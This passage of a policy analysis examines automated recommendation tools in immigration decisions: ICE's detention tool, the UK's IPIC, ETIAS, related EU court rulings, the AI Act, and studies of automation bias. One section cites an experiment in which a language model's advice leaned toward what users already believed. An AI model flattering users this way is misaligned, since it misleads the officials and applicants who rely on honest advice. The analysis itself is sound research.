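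### Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020 two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, sued ICE on behalf of everyone its New York office had detained without bond when the law allowed release. They alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody, instead of considering each person's case as the law requires.

ICE denied that any such policy existed. It argued that its officers considered each case and that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges (2,108 of 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year). It also pointed out that the tool was increasingly leaving decisions to supervisors and that officials were departing from its recommendations more often. On ICE's account, people were exercising more judgement than before.

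Judge Alvin Hellerstein wrote in the *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) that more referrals to supervisors did not explain the steep rise in detention, and that ICE had not claimed that the share of people with criminal records jumped around 2017. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and he barred the New York office from applying any practice "more stringent or more onerous" than those it had used before 6 June 2017.

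His ruling concerned the policy, which he inferred largely from the results. He did not need to decide whether the missing release recommendation had influenced anyone, and saw no need to determine exactly when between 2015 and 2017 the change took place. The case therefore supports the claim that New York had stopped making individual decisions, but it doesn't establish that the software was the reason.

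The office responded by adding a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons for each custody decision. An ICE official testified in November 2020 that nothing else about the decisions had changed, and that officers still considered the altered tool's recommendation. She also said that nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. Belsher and colleagues asked the judge to order a return to the earlier version of the tool.

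In a 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to decide each case individually. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) records that the detainees' lawyers went back to court in March 2025 to argue that ICE had broken the agreement. They said the New York office had released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025.

### What the British tool recommends

The Home Office has disclosed much less about IPIC than ICE had to disclose about its tool. The campaigning charity Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests before it obtained any details. The documents published with its *ICO complaint against UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) include reference manuals for caseworkers and managers, a training guide and a data protection assessment, some partly redacted.

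IPIC selects people from the Home Office's records and recommends them for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. These include detention, removal and the denial of services, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* (2025). An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that, under the disclosed manuals, officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

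The manuals are evidence that the rule exists, but we can't tell from them whether it leads officials to accept recommendations they would otherwise reject. To find out, we would need to compare acceptance rates for similar cases with and without the rule.

### How unequal effort changes a decision

An extra task can change a decision even if it leaves the official's opinion exactly as it was. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability $r$ that a recommendation is right. She attaches a value $v$ to making the correct decision, and writing an explanation costs her $c$ in time and trouble. Accepting is worth $rv$ to her on average, and rejecting is worth $(1-r)v-c$. She therefore rejects only if

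$$r < \frac{1}{2} - \frac{c}{2v}$$

If explaining a rejection takes no effort, an official rejects every recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If avoiding that effort is worth a fifth as much to her as a correct decision, she rejects only those she thinks are less than 40% likely to be right. Suppose she thinks 30 out of 100 recommendations are probably wrong, but gives ten of those a 40% to 50% chance of being right. She will then accept 80 recommendations instead of 70, including ten she thinks are probably wrong.

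The numbers are invented, and a conscientious official may care so much about deciding correctly that the extra effort of disagreeing hardly matters. It matters more when she is short of time. Unlike an officer who counts a non-approval twice, an official who accepts a recommendation to avoid paperwork has not misread the evidence, so teaching her what the output means would not help. The Home Office would have to change the form or give her more time.

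Police records offer some evidence that paperwork affects real decisions in this way. Hausman cites Mummolo's study of New York's police department, which began to require more documentation for street stops. Officers then made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband, so they apparently gave up many of the weaker stops. The extra effort was useful there because it fell on officers who wanted to interfere with someone, whereas under IPIC's rule it falls on officials who want to leave someone alone.

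ICE's rule looked fairer because officers had to explain any disagreement with the tool, in either direction. Before 2017, they sometimes had to explain why they had detained a low-risk person. Once ICE had changed the tool so that it could recommend only detention, the same rule required officers to explain only decisions not to detain.

An approve-only tool doesn't ask officers for reasons when they approve or refuse a file in the manual queue. But one decision can still take more work than the other, as in Croydon, where officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application. An officer must be satisfied on every requirement to approve an application, while one unmet requirement may be enough to refuse it, though she usually has to explain a refusal in writing. An authority could compare the work by timing approvals and refusals, without having to know what officers were thinking.

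### The Home Office's reply and the complaint

The Home Office's main reply is that people still make the decisions. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff may accept or reject them, and that there are no targets for either. *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say* (Booth, 2024) reports that the government also defends the tool as an efficient way of prioritising work, and that campaigners say it could make it too easy for officials to rubber-stamp decisions.

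The absence of targets is relevant because it removes one obvious pressure to accept a recommendation, but it doesn't remove the effort of writing an explanation. No one disputed that the official was free to reject a recommendation, just as ICE's officers were free to override their tool.

Recording why officials reject recommendations can show designers which rules select the wrong people and help managers check that officials aren't dismissing recommendations arbitrarily. Recording why they accept recommendations would serve both purposes too, and could reveal that an official had relied on an outdated record. If the Home Office can collect only one set of reasons, it should consider which mistake does more harm. A wrong acceptance may lead to someone's detention, while a wrong rejection may delay enforcement in a case that officials can look at again.

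Asking officials for reasons whether they agree or disagree with the tool would make the effort more equal, but it would also take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save. Officials might also fall back on a standard line, as British visa officers did when they recorded an application's routing. ICE officers in New York had to document every custody decision on a worksheet, yet according to Belsher and colleagues the release rate remained vanishingly low. Written reasons are unlikely to change much if nobody reads them and managers still expect the same result.

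Outsiders have had limited success finding out more. The regulator ruled on 11 November 2024 that the Home Office could keep parts of the IPIC documents secret to protect the operation of immigration controls (ICO, *Home Office*, 2024).

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International (2025) formally complained to the same regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International argues that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that they know too little about the tools to challenge them. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools.

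The unequal paperwork makes the claim about human review harder to check. An official who rejects a recommendation leaves a written explanation that an investigator can read, but if she accepts it, the form doesn't require her to record how long she studied the file.

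## The European travel authorisation and the EU's rules on human review

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is an online clearance that the EU is preparing for visitors who don't need a visa. A computer will approve most applications and refuse none. When it doesn't approve one, the official who decides will be able to see what prevented approval, whereas an officer who sees only that an approval is missing cannot. Unlike officials who use IPIC, ETIAS officials will have to record their reasons whether they approve or refuse.

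EU data-protection law and the EU's AI Act also restrict how authorities may use automated outputs. It is less clear whether they protect an applicant when an official misreads a missing approval as advice to refuse, because legislators and judges were mostly thinking of outputs that count against a person.

### How an application will reach an official

The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Applicants give their personal details, level of education and type of job. They also answer questions about criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country. An application then takes this route:

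1. The central computer compares it with EU, Europol and Interpol records, with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime, and with a set of screening rules.
2. If nothing matches and the applicant has answered no to the questions, the computer issues the authorisation.
3. If something matches, which the regulation calls a hit, staff at the Central Unit have 12 hours to check it. The unit belongs to Frontex, the EU's border agency. If the data turn out not to correspond and there is no other hit, the staff delete the hit and the computer issues the authorisation.
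4. If the match is real, or the staff still aren't sure who the applicant is, an official in a member state's national unit decides. An applicant who answered yes to a question goes straight to a national unit.

Some hits will concern the wrong person, because under the 2021 amendments a partial match with a record can be enough to produce a hit (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2019)4*, 2021).

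The screening rules target groups instead of known individuals. Frontex staff will write risk indicators that combine facts such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job. An indicator may not rest solely on sex or age, or use information that reveals such things as race, religion or political opinions. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* describes this as automated profiling, and the regulation also uses the word "profiling".

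A 2025 presentation for ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, estimated that about 95% of applications would take only minutes. *Preparing for Europe's Digital Borders*, a guide from the travel agents' association WTAAA, attributes a figure of over 95% to Frontex. These forecasts imply that people will handle about 5% of applications. National units should see fewer than that, because the Central Unit will remove false hits first. Because so few applications will be left for people to handle, a missing automatic approval will be stronger evidence against an applicant than it is in Canada, at least before anyone reads the file.

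ETIAS had not started by December 2026, so there are no decisions to study yet, only the rules. The EU had aimed for the last quarter of the year, but in August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported another delay. According to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, the official website still described the system as not operational in mid-November and said the launch date would be announced several months ahead. Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has told member states to expect a start in 2027.

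### What a national unit may and may not do

An official's duties depend on what matched. The table follows the regulation's original text. The 2021 amendments changed parts of that text and added a check against criminal conviction records.

| What stopped the automatic approval | What the national unit must do |
|---|---|
| The passport is reported lost, stolen, misappropriated or invalidated in the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database | Refuse |
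| The same database holds an alert refusing the applicant entry | Refuse |
| Another record matches, such as a past overstay or an earlier refusal | Assess the security or illegal immigration risk, then decide |
| The applicant answered yes to a background question | Assess the security or illegal immigration risk, then decide |
| The watchlist matches | Assess the security risk, then decide |
| A risk indicator matches | Assess the security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks individually, then decide |

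For the first two kinds of match, officials must refuse the application once the Central Unit has confirmed the match. A person has checked that the record belongs to the applicant, but nobody assesses whether she should be allowed to travel. A passport listed in Interpol's database of stolen documents requires an assessment, whereas Canada's internal guidance gave the same match as a possible ground for automatic refusal.

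The rule on risk indicators is the strictest. When an application matches a risk indicator, the national unit may "in no circumstances" decide automatically on that basis, and it must assess the applicant individually in every case. The official must record the results of the assessment and the justification for the decision. The system logs the official's identity, the time and the data used.

The European Parliament and Council did not, however, forbid the officer to give the match some weight. If she reads the file and refuses the applicant mainly because of the match, it isn't obvious that she has decided "automatically", although a court might find that she made no real individual assessment. The British guidance goes further by forbidding officers to use a complexity label as a basis for their assessment at all.

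An individual assessment also needs individual facts, and an ETIAS file will contain few of them. Suppose a risk indicator covers shop workers aged 20 to 30 from a certain city, because visitors of that description have often overstayed. A 24-year-old shop assistant who lives there applies. Her form gives her age, job and city, which produced the match, but no bank statement or letter from her employer. An official who counts her job and city as one doubt and the match as another is counting the same facts twice.

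The official can learn more about the shop assistant by consulting other EU databases or asking for more information, such as the name of her employer. The official can also invite her to an interview, but legislators expected officials to interview fewer than one applicant in 1,000. Once ETIAS is running, the EU could measure how often officials seek further evidence before they refuse someone who matched only a risk indicator. If they rarely do, most of those refusals will be based on little more than the profile.

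Other parts of the regulation favour the applicant. The national unit must issue the authorisation unless there are factual indications, or reasonable grounds based on them, that the applicant poses a risk. An official who is unsure whether there is enough reason to refuse can approve the application and flag it for a closer check by border guards. This gives the official an alternative to refusal in close cases, where a double count would matter most, though the traveller may face a longer inspection on arrival.

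Refused applicants will learn the ground for refusal and how to appeal. The ground may be as general as "poses an illegal immigration risk". Those who appeal can learn more, because the 2021 amendments give them access to the information in their application file, subject to data-protection rules.

The duty to give reasons has one large gap, which arises when a hit comes from another member state's data. The deciding unit must consult that state and must refuse if its opinion is negative. The other state has to give reasons for its opinion, but the deciding unit need not add its own. Europol's negative opinions aren't binding, though an official who approves an application against Europol's advice must justify doing so. She would also have to record a justification for refusing, so the difference in effort between approving and refusing is smaller than under IPIC's rule.

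### Two kinds of missing approval

Suppose the woman travelling with her son came from a visa-exempt country and wanted to visit a sister in Lisbon. Her son would have his own application, and his presence would not stop the computer from approving hers. Her file would reach an official only for a particular reason, such as a recorded overstay, a possible match with someone else's record, or a yes to one of the questions.

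In Canada, the applicant's file went to an officer because the tool had not classed it as simple, which alone was no reason to doubt her. In ETIAS, whatever prevents automatic approval is sometimes also a reason to refuse, and two kinds of match make refusal compulsory. IRCC's training message that a lack of automatic approval is not a recommendation to refuse would therefore be wrong for some ETIAS files. Officials will need a separate explanation of each kind of match.

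The term "hit" covers both a recorded overstay, which is a fact about the applicant, and a risk-indicator match, which describes people who resemble her. An official who has seen many hits end in compulsory refusal may come to distrust any application with a hit, even when the match proves very little. Designers could reduce this risk by showing the kind of match instead of the label "hit".

Under the regulation, when a national unit consults another member state or Europol, the consulted party has 60 hours to reply, and failure to reply counts as a positive opinion. Officials don't have to guess whether silence is a warning. The same approach would work for an approve-only tool if the law or the department's rules stated that a non-approval counts neither for nor against the applicant.

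The screening rules could also recreate the feedback loop from the British streaming tool, because the Commission must define risks using statistics that include unusually high refusal rates for specific groups. The Commission must review the risks at least every six months, and Frontex must evaluate its indicators before and after using them. An advisory board on fundamental rights, which Frontex describes as independent, will also carry out regular evaluations, but it can only make recommendations.

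According to Frontex's *ETIAS Central Unit*, an annual report will give the number of authorisations issued automatically, the number issued after manual processing, and the number of refusals. Since applications can be refused only after manual processing, readers should be able to calculate the refusal rate for manually processed applications. If officials approved 30,000 by hand and refused 10,000, for example, the rate would be 25%. To test whether officials read a missing automatic approval as advice to refuse, researchers would also need the refusal rate for each kind of match, excluding compulsory refusals.

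### The ruling on passenger records

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on a system with a similar structure. Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines pass booking data to national units that look for people connected with terrorism and serious crime. The units compare the data with databases and with criteria they set in advance. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that a person must review every positive match individually.

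A Belgian human-rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a press release on the ruling, the Court upheld the directive but limited the powers it grants to what is strictly necessary. The Court also made the system's legality depend heavily on human review. Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the judges acknowledged a "fairly substantial" number of false positives and held that the system's suitability essentially depends on reviewers catching them.

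The judgment cites figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that reviewers rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people the computers flagged, so the reviewers did not simply accept every match. The figures don't show how many of the matches they accepted were also wrong.

The Court also required member states to give reviewers clear rules. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that these must include objective criteria for verifying a match, and that the person affected must know the relevant facts when deciding whether to go to court. The judges ruled out machine-learning systems that could change the assessment process without human review, as IEU Monitoring reports.

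The fundamental rights the Court relied on also apply to ETIAS, although the case was not about ETIAS. A refused traveller could use the ruling to argue that an official needs written criteria to make a proper individual assessment, and that "poses an illegal immigration risk" is too little information for the traveller to decide whether to appeal.

The judgment helps less with a tool like Canada's, even if an EU country adopted one. A reviewer of passenger records checks whether a match is correct, but an official using such a tool can misread a correct non-approval. Criteria for verifying matches would not catch that mistake. The authority would need a rule about what officials may infer from a non-approval, which the judgment does not directly require.

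### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not obviously apply to a visa that an official refused.

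In December 2023 the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

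The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to.

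A refused visa applicant could base an argument on this ruling. The tool processed her personal data automatically and put her in the group it did not approve. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation, so it should not matter that the result was a category rather than a number. If officials draw strongly on that result when they refuse people, the non-approval affects her as much as a poor credit score would.

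The authority would answer that there was no adverse output. A poor credit score is a negative prediction about a person, whereas a non-approval may mean only that a child is on the application. Formally, it sends the applicant to an official who can approve her. Article 22 normally entitles people to human intervention when an exception allows an automated decision, so it would be strange to treat referral to a human as the harm the law is meant to prevent.

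This objection is strong only if officials actually assess the files afresh. In SCHUFA, the Court looked at how lenders used the score as well as what it was meant to be. If officials refused almost everyone a tool had not approved, and did so because the approval was missing, the absence of a written "refuse" should not be a defence for the authority.

That would be very hard to prove, and the misreading can do harm even when its influence is much weaker. Suppose officials refuse 40 of every 100 files in a manual queue, but would have refused only 38 if they had not known that the tool had left them unapproved. Two people are refused visas because the tool did not approve them. Officials still approve the other 60, so a court would be unlikely to find that they generally draw strongly on the non-approval. The two applicants would have to show that it decided their own cases, which is difficult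 if the written refusals mention only their savings.

Even a refusal rate close to 100% would not by itself show that the missing approval caused the refusals, because they could come from the office's policy instead, as ICE's records from New York suggest.

An applicant who won the argument would also get an unusual remedy. If the law authorised the non-approval as an automated decision, the safeguards would include human intervention, but a human has already assessed her application. To give her anything new, the authority would have to offer a second assessment by someone who did not know about the non-approval or had clear instructions to disregard it. The argument matters less for ETIAS applicants, because the ETIAS regulation already rules out refusals based only on automated processing.

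### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override that output when necessary.

Correct interpretation is the most useful of these requirements for a non-approval. The freedom to override won't help an officer who misreads a non-approval, because the tool has made no recommendation that she could override. A general warning about automation bias might meet the awareness requirement, but to interpret the output correctly, she would also need to know why the tool passed the file on.

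Article 14 does not require authorities to show that their officials are free of automation bias. A provider could supply a good manual and a clear interface, and an authority could train its staff, without anyone comparing refusal rates before and after the authority began using the tool.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses the risk posed by someone who wants to enter a member state, and AI that helps authorities examine visa applications. A system is exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not significantly influence the decision. A department might claim this exemption for a tool that only sorts files by complexity. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that predicts eligibility from personal characteristics would probably remain high-risk.

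The Act also covers only artificial intelligence, and its recitals exclude systems that simply carry out rules written entirely by people. Article 14 would therefore not cover an approve-only tool with hand-written rules, like Canada's for work permits. The ETIAS screening rules may also fall outside the Act if the computer only compares applications with indicators that Frontex staff wrote.

None of the Act's high-risk duties apply to migration systems yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed uses, including migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

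Under the Act's transitional rules, high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Under a separate rule in the text adopted in 2024, AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases, including ETIAS, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they are in service before 2 August 2027.

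The launch date could therefore decide when Article 14 applies to any AI in ETIAS. Narcity cites a Polish newspaper report that the Polish government expects a start between April and June 2027. That would be just before the August cut-off and would leave more than three years to comply. On the 2024 wording, components that first entered service after the cut-off would not get that extra time, so another delay to ETIAS could bring the human-oversight duties forward.

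## Experiments on how officials use automated advice

The AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias. Experiments on officials have found less of this bias than the cockpit studies suggest. Officials tend to trust advice that agrees with what they already think, and they sometimes notice when advice is wrong. These experiments all used explicit advice, such as a score or a recommended action, so they apply only by analogy to cases where an automatic approval is missing. Other research suggests that the mix and order of files in a queue can affect decisions even without advice.

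### Predictions about teachers

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three survey experiments from the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust machines too much, those who were told it came from an algorithm should have followed it more often. The researchers found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

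Every participant in this experiment received advice, and only its source varied, whereas some participants in Skitka's flight simulator had no advice. Suppose participants followed the advice in 60 of 100 cases, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, when the other evidence justified following it in only 40. The experiment would show no difference between the groups, although both gave the advice too much weight. The result is therefore evidence against special deference to machines, but it doesn't show that people give automated advice the right weight.

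The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence did not differ significantly between the algorithm's advice and the expert's.

The third experiment repeated the design with civil servants and did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination because they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal exposed how the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because it included no civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other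 ways, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

### Police officers and escape routes

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested advice that agreed or disagreed with professional judgement. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to imagine helping to close off the area around a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. For each crime, an officer chose between two places to go, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. Interviews with police had established which place officers would normally favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, they would favour the place near the motorway, because robbers usually flee in fast cars.

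The officers completed 294 of these scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in the recommendation averaged about 5.3 when it matched professional judgement and 4.9 when it did not. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias.

The officers' choices support this less strongly than their trust ratings do. The researchers report that officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but they don't directly compare how often officers followed each kind of recommendation. They estimate that the gap in trust alone would raise the share of recommendations followed only from about 57% to 59%.

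The same estimates imply that officers followed about 58% of all recommendations. Of the 294 recommendations, 162 were for the place that officers were expected to reject, so officers who ignored the system and always chose the place they were expected to prefer would have matched its recommendation only 45% of the time. The advice therefore probably led officers to choose some places they would not otherwise have picked.

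Selten and colleagues could have measured this influence directly by using a fifth group of officers, who chose without a recommendation, but they left that group out of the analysis because its answers could not be used to test any of their hypotheses. The study was also limited because only 152 of about 400 officers responded to the survey, and their answers had no consequences. Neither place was objectively wrong, so the researchers could not count errors as Skitka did.

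### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Officials may be more careful when a real person is affected. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions by call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was very high, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

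A technical fault then fed wrong data into some of the calculations, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports.

The tool influenced which reports the screeners sent for investigation. They sent about 45% of all reports both before and after they started using it, but among reports that belonged in the highest-risk group according to the recalculated scores, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

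Even so, screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they referred for investigation almost 60% of those whose scores were too low and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, as the county accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

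A non-approval is more like a score that is too high, because it can only count against the person. Screeners corrected inflated scores less often, and treated these reports clearly differently only if the displayed score was in the highest range. Of all the reports the tool placed in the highest-risk group, they sent 66% for investigation. For reports placed there by mistake, the rate was 57%. So they caught some of the mistakes, even though they had to find a supervisor to disagree with the tool. But 57% is still well above the overall rate of 45%, and we don't know how many of these families they would have sent for investigation without the tool.

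Among reports that truly belonged in the highest-risk group, screeners sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, including the 13-percentage-point rise in that share when the tool was introduced. Reports with wrong scores may have differed in other ways, such as callers describing more alarming events. The researchers can't rule this out because they could not assign the errors at random.

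De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still look up the original records and partly because they had learned to decide without a score. The researchers ask whether staff who start after a tool arrives would do as well. The same question applies to visa officers who have only worked on sorted files.

Officials in different jobs also seem to resist different kinds of mistake. The screeners were best at catching scores that understated the danger to a child. According to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, when Maryland judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors, they tended to discount those that were too harsh and were more likely to accept those that were too lenient for violent offenders. ICE's officers, by contrast, overrode most recommendations to release people but almost none to detain them. Officials may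 therefore be quicker to question advice if following it could lead to the mistake they fear most. Visa departments check approvals more closely than refusals, so their officers may learn to question favourable results more than unfavourable ones.

The field evidence on selective adherence is mixed. After the hotline began using the tool, screeners sent more of the highest-risk reports about both Black and White children for investigation, with a slightly larger increase for White children. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones. The failure to find selective adherence among Dutch civil servants therefore doesn't rule it out among other officials.

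### Advice from language models

A language model can both recommend a result and argue for it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money and whether to support a public policy. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, and the model then gave advice framed disproportionately in favor of that view.

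In the earlier studies, officials had to choose for themselves which advice to trust. A language model that adapts to its user can do some of this selection. If an officer tells it that she is inclined to refuse an application, its answer may emphasise the reasons for refusal. The participants were not officials deciding cases, and agreeable advice does not necessarily change a decision. The risk does not currently arise in the same form at IRCC, which does not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications.

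*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) is more relevant to non-approvals. The "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice, in this case an algorithm whose workings participants could not see. It answered either "Over 21" or "Under 21". The researchers conclude that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength, as Bayes' rule would require. An officer who sees a non-approval has even less information. She is therefore unlikely to weigh it exactly according to its strength as evidence across the whole queue, and could give it much more weight than that or none.

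Officials also use a tool for months or years, whereas most experiments observe a few decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to measure an algorithm's effect on people who use it repeatedly. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. Officers who confirm 99.5% of a tool's approvals are using such a system. Police officers who see a mock tool three times may be more sceptical of it than visa officers are of a tool that has given them thousands of correct approvals.

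### How the queue itself may affect decisions

In the worked example based on Canada's pilot, about 30% of applicants in the manual queue were ineligible, compared with 20% overall. Would an officer who didn't know that a tool existed still decide a borderline application differently in that queue?

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were more likely to decide one way if they had just decided the other way, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. A judge who had just refused asylum, for example, was more likely to grant it in the next case.

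The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of identical results makes a different result more likely. When people imagine a series of coin flips, they switch between heads and tails too often. Chen and colleagues contrast this with a real sequence of 21 flips that contains a run of five heads and a run of five tails. A judge who makes the same mistake may find a fourth refusal in a row suspicious and look for a reason to grant the case.

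Because the manual queue contains more weak applications, it produces more runs of refusals. If officers refuse 20% of files and the files arrive in random order, the chance that any three consecutive files are all refused is 0.8%. At a 30% refusal rate, it is 2.7%. Chen and colleagues found that the effect was stronger after longer runs, among less experienced people, and when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time. The last two conditions are likely if a department sorts similar files into the same bin and sets high daily targets.

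The effect on the overall refusal rate would probably be small. Suppose officers are three percentage points less likely to refuse an application straight after a refusal. If 20% of applications follow a refusal, this lowers the refusal rate by 0.6 points, and if 30% do, by 0.9 points. The larger injustice is between individual applicants, because their chances depend partly on whether the officer refused the previous application.

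Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out another explanation, that judges compare each case with the one before. On this account, a modest bank balance would look better after an application with no savings. The explanation also predicts that a borderline applicant would do slightly better in a queue of weak files, but because of the previous file's quality rather than the decision on it.

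### When weak applications become common

Research on how a target's frequency affects people's judgments gives conflicting predictions. People who search images for a target, such as a tumour, usually miss it more often and raise fewer false alarms when it is rare than when it is common. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes this as largely a change in how much evidence people require before reporting a target. It also gives an example that closely parallels the manual queue. Perhaps 0.5% of images from routine breast screening show cancer, but the share is much higher among images referred to a radiologist after a suspicious first screening.

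If visa officers behave in the same way and treat ineligible applicants as the target, they will need less evidence to call an applicant ineligible in the manual queue than in an unsorted one, and so will refuse more borderline applicants.

In 2018 Levari and co-authors reported the reverse pattern, called prevalence-induced concept change. As examples of a category became rarer, people widened the category. For instance, they began to call purple dots blue when they were shown fewer and fewer blue dots. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found the same tendency when people judged which symptoms count as mental illness, although the effects were small.

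Strong applications have become rarer in the manual queue, so officers might begin to count borderline applications as strong and approve more of them. Their idea of a weak application might also narrow as weak ones become common.

| Tendency | What changes in the manual queue | Prediction for a borderline applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the opposite way from last time | More files follow a refusal | Slightly better chance on average, depending on the previous file |
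| Reporting a target more readily when it is common | Weak applications are more common | Worse chance |
| Widening a category when it becomes rare | Strong applications are rarer | Better chance |

The second and third predictions contradict each other, and researchers have looked for conditions that favour one or the other. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each judgement if they were right. Visa officers rarely learn whether their refusals were right. Researchers are still studying this question. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) bring together earlier studies of it in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

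Experience may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare. If visa officers followed this pattern, a sorted queue would make experienced officers stricter and new ones more lenient. A department that looked only at its average refusal rate might miss both effects, because they would partly cancel out. But the difference between the groups was modest, and a new visa officer has at least some training.

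These studies also involve much larger differences than Canada's pilot probably created. Caruso and colleagues mention cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where well under 1% of cases contain a target. A rise from 20% to 30% may have little effect on an officer. The low-risk travel authorisation in the earlier example is closer to the laboratory studies, because the ineligible share rises from 2% of all applicants to 38% of those left for officials. An officer who moved from an unsorted queue to those remaining cases would notice the difference within a day.

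### What explicit advice can reveal about a missing approval

None of these studies randomly varied whether officials knew that a tool had not approved a file. Someone may have run such an experiment elsewhere, but studies of explicit advice cannot replace it. Among the studies of real officials, Selten and colleagues dropped the officers who received no recommendation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded the 7.5% of reports for which the tool displayed no score. Those cases would not have shown how officials interpret a missing approval, because the police officers had no reason to think that a tool had assessed the situation without approving it, and the hotline tool gave no score when it had too little information.

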